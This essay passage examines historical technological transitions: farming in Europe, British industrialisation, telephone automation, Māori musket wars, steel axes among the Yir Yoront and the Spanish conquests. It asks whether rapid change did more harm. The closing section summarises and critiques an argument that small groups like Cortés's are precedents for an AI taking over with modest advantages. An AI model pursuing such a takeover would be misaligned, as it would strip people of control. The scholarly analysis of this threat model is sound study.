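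Farming appears to have done more harm in central and southeast Europe, where it came from outside. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adults from the region and described impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

This is some evidence that a slower transition did less harm, but the regions differed in more than speed. Crops from southwest Asia grew less reliably in the colder north, and migration changed the genetic make-up of Europe's population. Speed is also unlikely to explain most of the harm, because the recovery took six thousand years, or about two hundred generations. Nearly all the people who grew up short in that time were born long after farming arrived, so spreading its arrival over another century or two would have done little to help them.

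Most of the harm therefore resembles the state risk of the previous section. It came from living with a poor diet and crowded villages, so it grew with the time people spent in those conditions, and reaching better ones sooner would have reduced it. Milk may have been one improvement. In central and northern Europe, people grew bigger at about the time natural selection was spreading gene variants that let adults digest milk sugar. Micó Pérez and colleagues found that one such variant was associated with greater height in ancient people, although it isn't today. But selection took thousands of years to spread these variants, and people could not have sped it up.

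### Population booms and busts

The number of people grew as farming spread, which is puzzling if farming made them less healthy. Archaeologists have no censuses for the Neolithic, so they often use radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population. More people leave more hearths, bones and charred seeds for archaeologists to find and date.

Each radiocarbon date is a range of probable years. Archaeologists first group dates from the same site that are close in time, so that a heavily studied village doesn't seem more populous than it was. They then add up the ranges for a region and compare the resulting curve with thousands of curves simulated under steady growth, to see which rises and falls are too large to be chance.

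In 2013 archaeologists applied this method to 7,944 dates from 12 regions of western Europe. In ten of the regions, population rose significantly when farming arrived and later dropped back to the long-term trend. In Scotland and Ireland it fell well below the trend. Most regions show signs that population fell by 30 to 60 per cent at some point, about the share historians think died in the Black Death.

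The proxy has several weaknesses. Remains survive better in some soils than in others, and archaeologists like to date the first farmers in a region, which could create a false boom. A local fall may also mean that people moved away. But most regions had more than one boom and bust, and the proxy rose and fell at roughly the same time in Ireland, Scotland and southern England, so people were probably not just moving between them. Pollen records of forest clearance in Britain and the settlement counts in *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) also support the pattern. Cemeteries give weaker support. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) checked the proportion of young people among the dead and found signs of growth after farming arrived, but the uncertainty was too wide to confirm the later fall.

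A fall of this size would be a catastrophe if it came as sudden mass death, but a population that halves over three centuries shrinks by less than a quarter of a per cent a year. Slightly lower birth rates or steady emigration could cause that without anyone noticing a collapse.

The causes of the busts are also uncertain. The 2013 analysis found little connection with seven climate records, whereas *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) links the population cycles of whole continents to climate. Another possibility, still speculative, is that farmers multiplied until they exhausted their soils. If so, speed could have mattered, because a slower-growing population would have had more time to change its methods as yields fell.

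### Plague and the later decline

Between about 3300 and 2900 BCE, populations fell across much of Europe. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (2024) reports DNA from plague bacteria in at least 17 per cent of the 108 people tested from nine Scandinavian tombs. The disease spread through the community three times in about 120 years. A tomb at Bury, near Paris, contains burials from before and after the decline. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic decline* (2026) compares 132 genomes from the tomb and shows that the later dead came largely from a different population, whose ancestors had moved from the south.

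Finding plague in the dead doesn't prove that it caused the decline, and some archaeologists blame an agricultural crisis instead. Plague also didn't need farming villages to spread. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (2026) identifies it in 18 of 46 people who lived by hunting and fishing in Siberia. Farming had already been in Scandinavia for about seven hundred years when the decline began, so if farming contributed, it was probably because of how people had come to live rather than because they had adopted it too abruptly.

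### Why farmers could not go back

Population growth made farming hard to give up, even for people who found it unhealthy. Farming feeds far more people from the same land than foraging does. LaPolice and colleagues assumed in their simulations that farmers lived at twenty times the density of foragers. At that ratio, a valley that could support 100 foragers could support 2,000 farmers. If all 2,000 returned to foraging, 1,900 would have to leave or starve.

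Populations grew partly because settled women had children closer together, as *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* (2016) notes in its account of early farming in India. Feeding more children meant clearing more land, which left fewer wild plants and animals to live on. As each generation added people, it became harder to return to hunting and gathering, which could feed fewer of them.

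This outcome could come about without anyone choosing it, and people could lose the option of returning to foraging early on. Growth of 0.5 per cent a year, near the top of the regional rates inferred from radiocarbon dates, doubles a population in about 140 years. If the valley began with as many people as foraging could support, half of its inhabitants would then depend on farming. At the 3 per cent a year that Pinhasi and colleagues assumed for farmers on new land, the doubling would take less than 25 years. The full twentyfold increase would take about six centuries at the slower rate and one century at the faster.

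So slower growth would have given people more time to turn back, but this would have helped only if they had realized in time what farming was doing to their health. A loss of a few centimetres in height over many generations would have been hard to notice. The ratchet is a form of lock-in that both slow and fast change can produce, and it helps explain how farming could last even where it left people shorter or sicker.

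### What happened to the foragers

People in Neolithic Europe as a whole had about 80 per cent farmer and 20 per cent forager ancestry, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026). The forager share rose over time as farming communities absorbed their neighbours. In some parts of Europe, the two groups lived near each other for up to two thousand years before mixing extensively.

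Farming reached Britain about a thousand years after it reached the nearest parts of continental Europe, and archaeologists long disagreed about whether migrants had brought it or local foragers had adopted it. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) tested this by comparing the genomes of 6 British foragers and 67 people from Neolithic Britain. The foragers descended almost entirely from western European foragers. The Neolithic people got about three-quarters of their ancestry from farmers from around the Aegean, and most of their forager ancestry probably came from foragers on the continent rather than in Britain.

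Brace and colleagues found clear signs of recent mixing between farmers and foragers only in western Scotland, where two people from a cave had forager ancestors about four generations back, though the estimate is rough. Forager ancestry later recovered on the continent, but not anywhere in Britain. From radiocarbon dates, the team estimated that farmers arrived between 3975 and 3722 BCE and reached central England, the last region they studied, between 59 and 386 years later. The change replaced most of the island's ancestry in roughly two to thirteen generations.

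Farmers could have largely replaced the foragers' ancestry without killing them. If farmers outnumbered foragers twenty to one and absorbed them all peacefully, only about 5 per cent of later ancestry would come from foragers. Foragers may also have lost their hunting grounds, had fewer surviving children or caught new diseases. Ancient DNA can show who left descendants, but usually not how the other lines ended. The British sample is also small, and the most recent forager in it with no farmer ancestry may have died centuries before the farmers arrived.

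A more productive way of life evidently did not protect farmers permanently from being replaced themselves. In *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, Armit and Reich (2021) discussed the massive genetic turnover in Britain around the arrival of a new style of pottery, long after farming had begun. Their two hypotheses were colonisation and a more gradual drift of people with steppe ancestry.

The long coexistence of foragers and farmers on the continent suggests that the foragers might have done better if farming had advanced more slowly, because the two groups would have had more time to mix. But Britain may have had unusually few foragers, and the farmers who crossed the Channel had two thousand years' experience of farming in northern and western Europe. Either could explain why so little British forager ancestry survived, regardless of how fast farming spread.

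Northern Europe is the more useful comparison, because a short growing season slowed the spread of farming there. In the eastern Baltic, people descended from local foragers adopted pottery around 5400 BCE but kept hunting and gathering, and large-scale farming was not established for another three thousand years or more. In Scandinavia, foraging also lasted long after the first farmers arrived, but the two groups remained genetically distinct, and the arrival of farming still brought a break in ancestry. A slower advance into Britain would have given its foragers more generations to learn farming or marry into farming families, but the evidence from Scandinavia suggests that time alone might not have been enough.

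## What did industrialisation do to the people who lived through it?

Industrialisation moved fast enough for one person to live through most of it. A girl born in Lancashire in 1770 might learn to spin at home, lose that work to spinning machines, marry a hand weaver and live to see power looms ruin his trade too. But few Britons worked in factories. Textile mills, by far the largest group of factories, employed just under 600,000 people in 1850, about 6 per cent of a workforce of nearly ten million. The mills employed fewer people than domestic service and less than a third as many as farming. Most people felt industrialisation through their wages, the price of food and the state of the towns they moved to.

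### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels argued in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* that factory owners were growing rich while their workers gained nothing. Economic historians still disagree about how right he was. For *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein collected data on manual workers' earnings and the prices they paid, and allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

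*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) uses Feinstein's wage estimates to compare wages with output in Britain. Between 1780 and 1840, a period Allen named after Engels, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) found that wages also became more unequal between 1770 and 1840, which the average does not show.

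Gregory Clark is more optimistic. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), he used builders' wages and found no trend before 1800. For the industrial revolution, he estimates that wages grew faster than Feinstein found, and that output per person rose by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73 per cent in Crafts's estimate. On these figures, workers gained more than their employers did.

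The dispute over wages is mainly about prices, since the same pay buys more if the cost of living is lower. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen combined what he judged the best price series from both sides, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's index than to Clark's. The dispute over output is partly about tax evasion. Clark believes people hid more income from the tax collector in 1801 than earlier historians had allowed for, which would mean the economy was already larger then and grew less afterwards. His evidence is rents from charity records. Allen objected that these were rents on new leases, which are higher than average rents when prices are rising, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars. Even Clark's index shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. The stagnation was therefore probably real, but its severity is uncertain.

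Over the whole century, the optimists have a better case. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* reports that the share of national income going to the poorest 65 per cent fell from about 29 per cent in 1760 to 25 per cent in 1860. Because income per person doubled, their average real income still rose by over 70 per cent. But a labourer who started work in 1790 and was dead by 1840 did not live to see all of that rise.

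### Was the pause a cost of speed?

In Allen's explanation, new technology made investment in mills, housing and canals more profitable. The rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20 to over 40 per cent, while labour's fell from about 60 per cent to around half. In Allen's model only property owners save, so the money for investment had to come from those higher profits. Once investment had caught up with the new technology, wages could rise in line with output.

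Allen's growth rates don't show wages doing worst when the economy was changing fastest. This weakens the case that speed caused the harm, although technology did advance faster than the savings needed to use it.

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Total factor productivity, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.39% |
| 1800–30 | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.00% |
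| 1830–60 | 1.12% | 0.94% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.89% | 1.61% |

Wages stagnated from 1800 to 1830, then grew strongly while productivity was growing even faster. If speed caused the harm, it did so through the sudden acceleration after 1800 rather than through a high rate of change as such.

Population growth also contributed to the pause in wage growth. When Allen simulated the industrial revolution without population growth, the pause disappeared, because investors no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But population growth can't have caused the pause by itself, since Britain's population grew just as quickly after 1860, when wages were rising. When Allen held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, inequality didn't rise, but nobody got richer either.

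Other historians blame bad harvests, the wars with France and the Corn Laws, which kept out imported grain and made bread expensive. Allen thinks these were incidental because the model reproduces the pause without them. But that doesn't rule them out, and if they were important, slower industrialisation would have helped little.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, goes further and doubts that employers took a much larger share at all. Crafts measured wages both by the goods workers buy and by the goods they make. If cloth halves in price while bread stays the same, a mill worker on the same pay can buy no more bread than before, but the employer must sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage. Crafts found that wages measured in this second way roughly kept up with productivity, so labour's share of national income changed little. According to earlier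 figures from Crafts, quoted by the think tank ITIF (2020), wages rose by 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by only 16 per cent.

On Crafts's account, workers gained little because productivity grew slowly. His low estimate of productivity growth for 1801–30 is less than a third of the figure in Allen's table. In the working-paper version, Crafts advised economists who want an example of rapid automation badly damaging labour's share of income to "look elsewhere". If Allen is right, a gentler acceleration might have spared workers some of the pause in wage growth, but if Crafts is right, they needed technology to improve faster.

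### The hand weavers

Average pay can stagnate while some workers' pay collapses. Spinning machines came first, from the 1770s, and many home spinners who lost their work moved into weaving, which was booming because yarn had become cheap. About a generation later, weaving was mechanised too. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, drawing on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reports that a power loom could do the work of 10 to 20 hand weavers and that the new factories needed few people to run them. Hand weavers' average pay in the cotton trade fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 by 1820, and, unlike the spinners, they had no neighbouring trade to enter.

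The dates don't perfectly fit the story that power looms drove down hand weavers' pay. Contemporaries counted only about 2,400 power looms in Britain in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, when there were some 240,000 cotton hand weavers. Even if each loom replaced 20 weavers, the looms of 1813 could have replaced only a fifth of them, and hand weavers' pay had already been falling for years. Hand weaving was easy to learn, so people had crowded into it while pay was good, and discharged soldiers joined them after the war ended in 1815. Prices also fell in those years, so what a weaver could buy fell less than pay in pence did.

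Power looms then multiplied to about 100,000 by 1833, and by 1850 fewer than 50,000 hand weavers remained in cotton. The decline took roughly thirty years, or one working life, so if nobody had entered the trade after 1820, most of it could have come from weavers growing old and retiring. But families went on teaching their children to weave, often because weaving at home was the only work nearby. A slower spread of power looms would have helped only if the next generation had used the time to leave the trade, and falling pay alone was evidently not enough to make them do so.

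In 1819, as Britain was industrialising, the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles* conceding that machines could leave workers redundant and worse off.

### Machine breaking

Some workers, known as the Luddites, tried to stop the machines. They began smashing stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. The government sent about 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death.

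Only some of the Luddites were resisting a new technology. The Nottinghamshire knitters worked on the stocking frame, which was more than two hundred years old, and were mostly protesting against low pay and employers who used it to make shoddy goods. The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, faced a sudden change. By the croppers' own count, quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 to 1,462 between 1806 and 1817, and of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 ended up out of work and another 1,445 had only part-time work. Few trades could absorb a loss that large in eleven years through retirement alone.

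A larger wave of machine breaking spread through the countryside in 1830. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned hayricks and destroyed threshing machines in the name of "Captain Swing". Threshing grain by hand had been their main winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify parishes with threshing machines, and matched these with a list of nearly 3,000 incidents. About 26 per cent of parishes with a machine had a riot, compared with 14 per cent of those without.

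Farmers may have bought threshing machines in places that were already troubled, which would explain why parishes with machines had more riots. To address this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Heavy soils suit wheat, which the early machines threshed best, so farmers there had more reason to buy one, whatever the mood of their labourers. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots. This is evidence that the machines caused unrest only if soil affected unrest in no other way. That is hard to be sure of, since wheat-growing districts differed from others in wages and in the seasons when work was scarce.

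Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with and without machines, rather than fast adoption with slow. But they also found that machines led to less rioting where labourers could find other work nearby, and to more where enclosure (the conversion of common land into private farms) had made them poorer. The damage therefore depended on how many displaced workers could find other jobs in the district. The riots also delayed mechanisation, though labourers in the south stayed poor. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for many years.

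Despite these conflicts, there was no lasting mass unemployment. In a post for the LSE about their 2015 paper on technological anxiety, Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth wrote that there is "scant evidence of widespread, long-term idle labour" in the industrial revolution. People at the time complained more about long hours and child labour than about unemployment. Those who predicted permanent unemployment had mostly considered machines that made existing goods with fewer workers, and overlooked the jobs that came with new products.

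Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth don't take this to mean that the transition was painless. By many estimates, wages took more than a working lifetime to reflect higher productivity. Vickers and Ziebarth point out that Britain's Old Poor Law, which parishes had used to support people after bad harvests, ended up supporting some of the workers displaced by machines. Low unemployment is therefore compatible with a great deal of disruption, as with the hand weavers, who had work but earned little.

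### Height

Wages are only part of a standard of living, so historians also use height, mainly from military records, as archaeologists use it for early farmers from skeletons. Roderick Floud and colleagues concluded in *Height, Health and History* (1990) that British men born up to about the 1820s were getting taller, and that those born in the following decades were shorter. John Komlos, using many of the same records, dated the decline from the late eighteenth century. The decline is hard to date partly because the army turned away short men and changed its minimum height with its need for soldiers, so historians have to estimate how many short men are missing from the records.

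Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz raised a more basic doubt about the height evidence in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017). Soldiers were volunteers, and healthy young men had less reason to enlist as civilian jobs improved, so recruits could get shorter while the population did not. A wide height gap between classes is not good evidence that factories did harm either. UnHerd cites a gap of more than five inches between rich and poor boys in 1790, but factories could not have caused much of it that early. The height evidence is consistent with harm in the 1830s and 1840s, but it is too weak to show how much.

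### Death in the towns

The evidence on mortality is more reliable. William Farr, the statistician who analysed England's first national death records, calculated that a child born around 1841 could expect to live 45 years in Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy in provincial cities of more than 100,000 people fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not get back to 34 until the 1850s. The average for England and Wales was about 41.

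Dirty water and overcrowding spread cholera, typhoid and diarrhoea, and coal smoke caused further deaths. Vickers and Ziebarth report research by Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon in which one standard deviation more local coal use, a large difference, raised infant mortality by around 7 per cent. Coal could account for about a third of the extra mortality in British towns. Many people who moved to towns for better pay also shortened their children's lives, and that harm has to be weighed against the higher wages.

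In a 1997 article, Szreter argued that rapid economic growth in general disrupts societies by uprooting people and breaking up the communities and authorities that had helped them, and that without political action this disruption leads to deprivation, disease and death. British towns had the wealth and, before long, the engineering to clean themselves up. But owners of small properties, who paid much of the local tax and had a strong voice on town councils, often voted against expensive waterworks. Councils began spending heavily only after more working men got the vote in 1867. A famous example is Birmingham, which bought its gas and water companies under Joseph Chamberlain in the 1870s.

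If, as Szreter argues, sewers had to wait for a change in politics, their timing did not depend on how fast towns grew. The safeguards in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worst case are similarly unaffected by speed. Slower urban growth would then not have brought the sewers sooner, but fewer people would have lived in towns without them in the meantime.

### Did faster-growing places do worse?

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued more generally that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". Polanyi's example was the enclosure of common land under the Tudors. Royal laws against enclosure failed to stop it, and later historians mocked the laws for that. Polanyi replied that the laws had slowed enclosure, which gave people who lost their land time to find other work in the growing wool industry.

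British cities offer some support for Polanyi. Between 1801 and 1841, London's population doubled while Liverpool's grew about three and a half times, and life expectancy in Liverpool was 11 years lower. London was far larger, so size alone can't explain the gap. Liverpool was also a port with relatively few factories, which suggests that crowding and bad housing did more harm than machinery. But Liverpool also received many poor migrants and had notoriously damp cellar dwellings, so comparing the two cities provides only weak evidence for Polanyi's view.

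Romola Davenport (2020) compared a wider range of places in *Urbanization and Mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* and found that mortality rose in the 1830s in many of them, including older towns, some rural districts and cities abroad. If rapid industrial growth had caused the rise, it should have been largest in new industrial towns. The rise was concentrated among children aged one to four and coincided with a more lethal form of scarlet fever. It also seems to have been less severe than Szreter and Mooney thought. Their figures for the 1820s depend heavily on Glasgow because England had no civil registration of deaths until 1837. Fast-growing towns were certainly deadly, but Davenport's work undermines the belief that their growth explains why mortality got worse when it did.

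Polanyi's argument fits countries that industrialised later less well, because many of them changed faster than Britain and suffered less. *Was Industrialization Hazardous to Your Health? Not in Sweden!*, a 1997 chapter by Lars Sandberg and Richard Steckel, shows that Swedes grew taller and lived longer as their country industrialised after 1870. Sweden had required smallpox vaccination since 1816, and its cities were laying water pipes and sewers by the time the factories came. Steckel and Floud compared several countries in the same volume and stressed the importance of whether a country industrialised before or after scientists understood that germs cause disease. In South Korea, life expectancy rose from about 55 to over 70 years during the 35 years when incomes grew tenfold.

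So fast growth did not have to shorten lives once people knew how to prevent infection and governments paid for it. This means that much of the illness in British towns came from industrialising first, before anyone knew what sanitation to build. If Britain had industrialised more slowly, it would have had fewer people in its cities when that knowledge arrived, unless the slowdown had also delayed the science. This doesn't refute Polanyi, who was writing about the time people need to adjust, because sewers would not have helped displaced weavers do that.

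### The telephone operators

In Britain, wages, war, disease and migration all changed at the same time, so none of the evidence cleanly isolates the effect of a sudden change. The United States offers a better test. In 1920 telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, made up about 2 per cent of American working women. AT&T then replaced most of them with dialling, one city at a time. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross measured the effect by comparing cities that switched at different times. In Massachusetts, for example, Lawrence switched in 1924 and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in 1939.

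Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date when US cities changed over to mechanical telephone exchanges. They focused on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had changed over by 1940. A city usually changed over all at once, and the switch took a few minutes. Afterwards, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

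To find out what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, ten years later. Many of the women had changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had built online. They compared these women with working neighbours of similar age and background, and with operators in cities that had not yet changed over.

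Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the same job, a reduction of about a third. Those still working had typically moved to occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. Women over 25 suffered most. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Older women lost more because they were more likely to have treated the job as a career.

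The next generation did much better. In cities that switched, young women were just as likely to have a job as in cities that did not. More of them became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had never employed any locally, and more worked in restaurants. Those aged 16 to 20 ended up in slightly lower-paid occupations. Employment could have fallen by as much as the number of operator jobs lost, though this is unlikely, and wages could have risen or fallen by up to 10 per cent without the study detecting it. Employment did fall in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, where few employers were hiring.

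Most of the harm, then, fell on people already in the job, and a slower change might have spared many of them. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year anyway. If a company had stopped hiring and operators had kept leaving at that rate, its workforce would have shrunk by 78 per cent in three years, about as much as dialling required, without anyone losing a job. Preparing an exchange for dialling took two or three years, so companies had roughly that much notice. But turnover was probably much lower among older career operators, who would have needed a longer transition or a different job.

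For young women entering the labour market, the local pace seems to have mattered less. Larger cities switched one exchange at a time instead of in one day, and Feigenbaum and Gross again found no fall in young women's employment there. The national pace may have mattered more. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains that AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators, although inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s. Only 32 per cent of its telephones had dials by 1930, and 60 per cent by 1940. A woman who lost her job in Lawrence in 1924 could still look for work at a switchboard in Lowell, and some displaced operators moved to other cities. If AT&T had converted the whole country in a single year, she would have been competing with operators from every other city for the same secretarial jobs.

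## What happens when a new technology arrives suddenly from outside?

The telephone operators in Lawrence lost their jobs to dialling, but American engineers had known about it for forty years. People who meet a technology from abroad may get no such warning. Māori in New Zealand went from owning no guns to fighting whole campaigns with them in about twenty years, while Europeans took nearly five centuries to get from their first cannon to the muskets of 1800.

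Technologies that arrive suddenly from outside come close to giving us the comparison we need between slow and fast change, because the same technology developed slowly in one place and arrived abruptly in another. But the foreigners who brought a tool often also brought germs, missionaries or an army, so the effects of the tool are hard to separate from the effects of everything else. The arrival of farming in Britain, where farmers replaced the foragers, may have been a similar case, but the farmers left no written accounts.

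### The Musket Wars

Māori tribes fought each other at close quarters with weapons of stone and wood long before Europeans came. In the early 1800s visiting ships began to sell them muskets, a few at a time. According to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, a broadcast history, many of these guns didn't fire and others blew up in the owner's face. In 1807 or 1808 about 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, took a handful of muskets on a raid. Their rivals Ngāti Whātua, who had no muskets, ambushed and beat them.

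Muskets became decisive once one tribe had hundreds and its neighbours had hardly any. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika came back from Sydney with hundreds of muskets, and over the next two years his forces defeated tribes around Auckland, Thames, Waikato and Rotorua. Other tribes then had an urgent reason to arm. Keane reports in *Musket wars* that in 1820 a musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, though the price later fell.

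Māori used potatoes, another European import, to feed war parties as well as to buy guns. Only men could grow kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, because its cultivation involved ritual. Women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also yielded more food per hectare, so men had more time to fight and could carry enough food to travel much further. A tribe that took captives could make them grow potatoes, trade the crop for more muskets and take more captives. The historian James Belich suggested calling the conflicts the potato wars.

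Historians also disagree about how much of the fighting imports caused. Angela Ballara argued that war was an established Māori response to an offence that peaceful means had failed to settle, and that muskets accelerated it. *The Earlier Musket Wars*, on the New Zealand Wars website, points out that not all historians accept her view of war as a constant of Māori life, and that some areas had escaped it. Hongi Hika had an old grievance because two of his brothers had died in the ambush of 1807–8. But muskets let him avenge it on a scale his father's generation could not have managed, and each defeat gave someone else a new grievance.

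Nobody counted the dead, but Keane estimates the toll at around 20,000, including indirect deaths, and other estimates go up to 40,000. NZHistory, a government history site, gives a total population of perhaps 100,000 at the time, so even the lower figure means about one person in five died over a few decades. Thousands more became slaves or refugees.

The fighting declined as muskets became common. Tribes redesigned their pā, or fortified villages, with an outer fence to slow a charge and a trench behind the inner fence from which defenders could shoot. Attacking such a place meant heavy losses. In 1832 Waikato tribes drove off an invasion by Ngāpuhi, who had crushed them ten years earlier under Hongi Hika. In the South Island, Ngāti Toa conquered widely until their opponents, Ngāi Tahu, had muskets too. A tribe that owned enough guns could also stop buying them and go back to ordinary farming.

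Parity was probably not the only reason for peace. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* adds that by the 1830s campaigns had become too great a burden and European diseases were killing many Māori. Missionaries were also urging chiefs to make peace. But events on the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres to the east, suggest how much parity mattered. In 1835 two mainland tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed there on a European ship. The islanders, the Moriori, had no muskets and followed an old law against killing. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only about a hundred Moriori were still alive. By then the mainland tribes, who all had muskets, had reached something close to a stalemate.

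### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

Steel axes are a more peaceful import, so they offer a better test of whether novelty alone can wreck a society. The Yir Yoront were hunter-gatherers on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked with them and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935. His 1952 paper, *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians*, describes what happened after missionaries began handing out the axes.

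Sharp started with the stone axe, which only men made and owned but women used most, to cut firewood. A woman or boy who needed an axe had to ask a husband, father or older brother, and each request confirmed who ranked above whom. Men got the stone from quarries about 400 miles to the south, through a chain of trading partners, in exchange for spears barbed with stingray spines. They met these partners at large dry-season gatherings, where people also held initiation ceremonies.

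The missionaries gave steel axes directly to women and young men. Many older men distrusted the mission and stayed away, so they now had to borrow axes from their wives and juniors. People with steel axes had little use for southern stone, so the trading partnerships weakened and the gatherings became less important. The new axe didn't raise output much, since by Sharp's account people used most of the time it saved for sleep.

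Yir Yoront myths assigned every familiar object to a clan and explained its origin, but they did not account for the steel axe or the other goods arriving with it. Sharp wrote that the axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He expected worse to follow, with people abandoning their beliefs altogether and becoming anxious or apathetic unless missionaries supplied a new religion.

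That prediction failed. In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor describes fieldwork that began in 1968 at Edward River, a mission settlement where many of the other groups Sharp described and some Yir Yoront had moved. Children and adults there could still recite their clans' totems. They had also adapted old myths to explain new facts, including one in which people who escape a burning hut before the fire touches them become the white people. Men still owned the axes, which women had to borrow. Taylor concluded that Sharp had witnessed a short-lived worry about how to secure a regular supply of European goods, which people at Edward River resolved by inviting the Anglicans to open a mission.

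Taylor's evidence comes mostly from neighbours of the Yir Yoront, and it is only partly reassuring. The settlement held its last big initiation ceremony in 1946, and by 1988 it suffered from heavy drinking, neglect of children and frequent violence. But by then people had also left the bush for a village that outsiders ran, so it would be unreasonable to blame these problems on the axe.

Even the harm Sharp did observe depended less on pace than on who received the axes. If the missionaries had given out the same number over sixty years, women and young men would still have gotten their own, and the older men would still have lost control of the axes. Sharp also described the loss mainly from the older men's point of view, and a woman who no longer had to ask for an axe to cut firewood may have seen it differently.

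### The Spanish conquests

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. Two years later he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws a general lesson from these conquests and from those of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. A small group can sometimes take over a vast region when its technology and diplomatic skill are better than its opponents', but not much better. Kokotajlo wanted to show that an AI might not need godlike powers to do the same. Whether the lesson holds depends on how much the Spaniards' own advantages contributed. According to ICT, a news outlet for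 Indigenous affairs, the historian Matthew Restall attributed the Aztec defeat to disease, local political rivalries and Spanish steel.

The main objection from Kokotajlo's readers was about disease. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. The new Aztec ruler drove the Spaniards out of the capital but died of the disease within months. Before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the emperor and his heir, and two surviving sons had fought a civil war over the throne. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* cites estimates that the Indigenous population of North America eventually fell by up to 90 per cent. One reader, Matthew Barnett, argued that an empire that has lost that many people and its chain of command has practically ceased to exist.

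Kokotajlo first cautioned that small advantages might be enough only in times of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. Cortés had found his most important allies before smallpox struck, and the epidemic killed those allies too. Albuquerque had no help from disease, although Barnett replied that taking ports is much easier than conquering a civilisation. The timing supports Kokotajlo's view of how Cortés survived his first year in Mexico. It is much weaker evidence about the siege of Tenochtitlan, which came after the epidemic, or about Peru, where the epidemic came before the conquest.

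The local allies are harder to fit into a story about a small group defeating an empire. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards joined the final assault alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards were at most slightly over 1 per cent of the army. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, shows that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. Many recent historians share this emphasis. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books that mostly ask why so many different groups joined forces, rather than how a few Spaniards could beat an empire.

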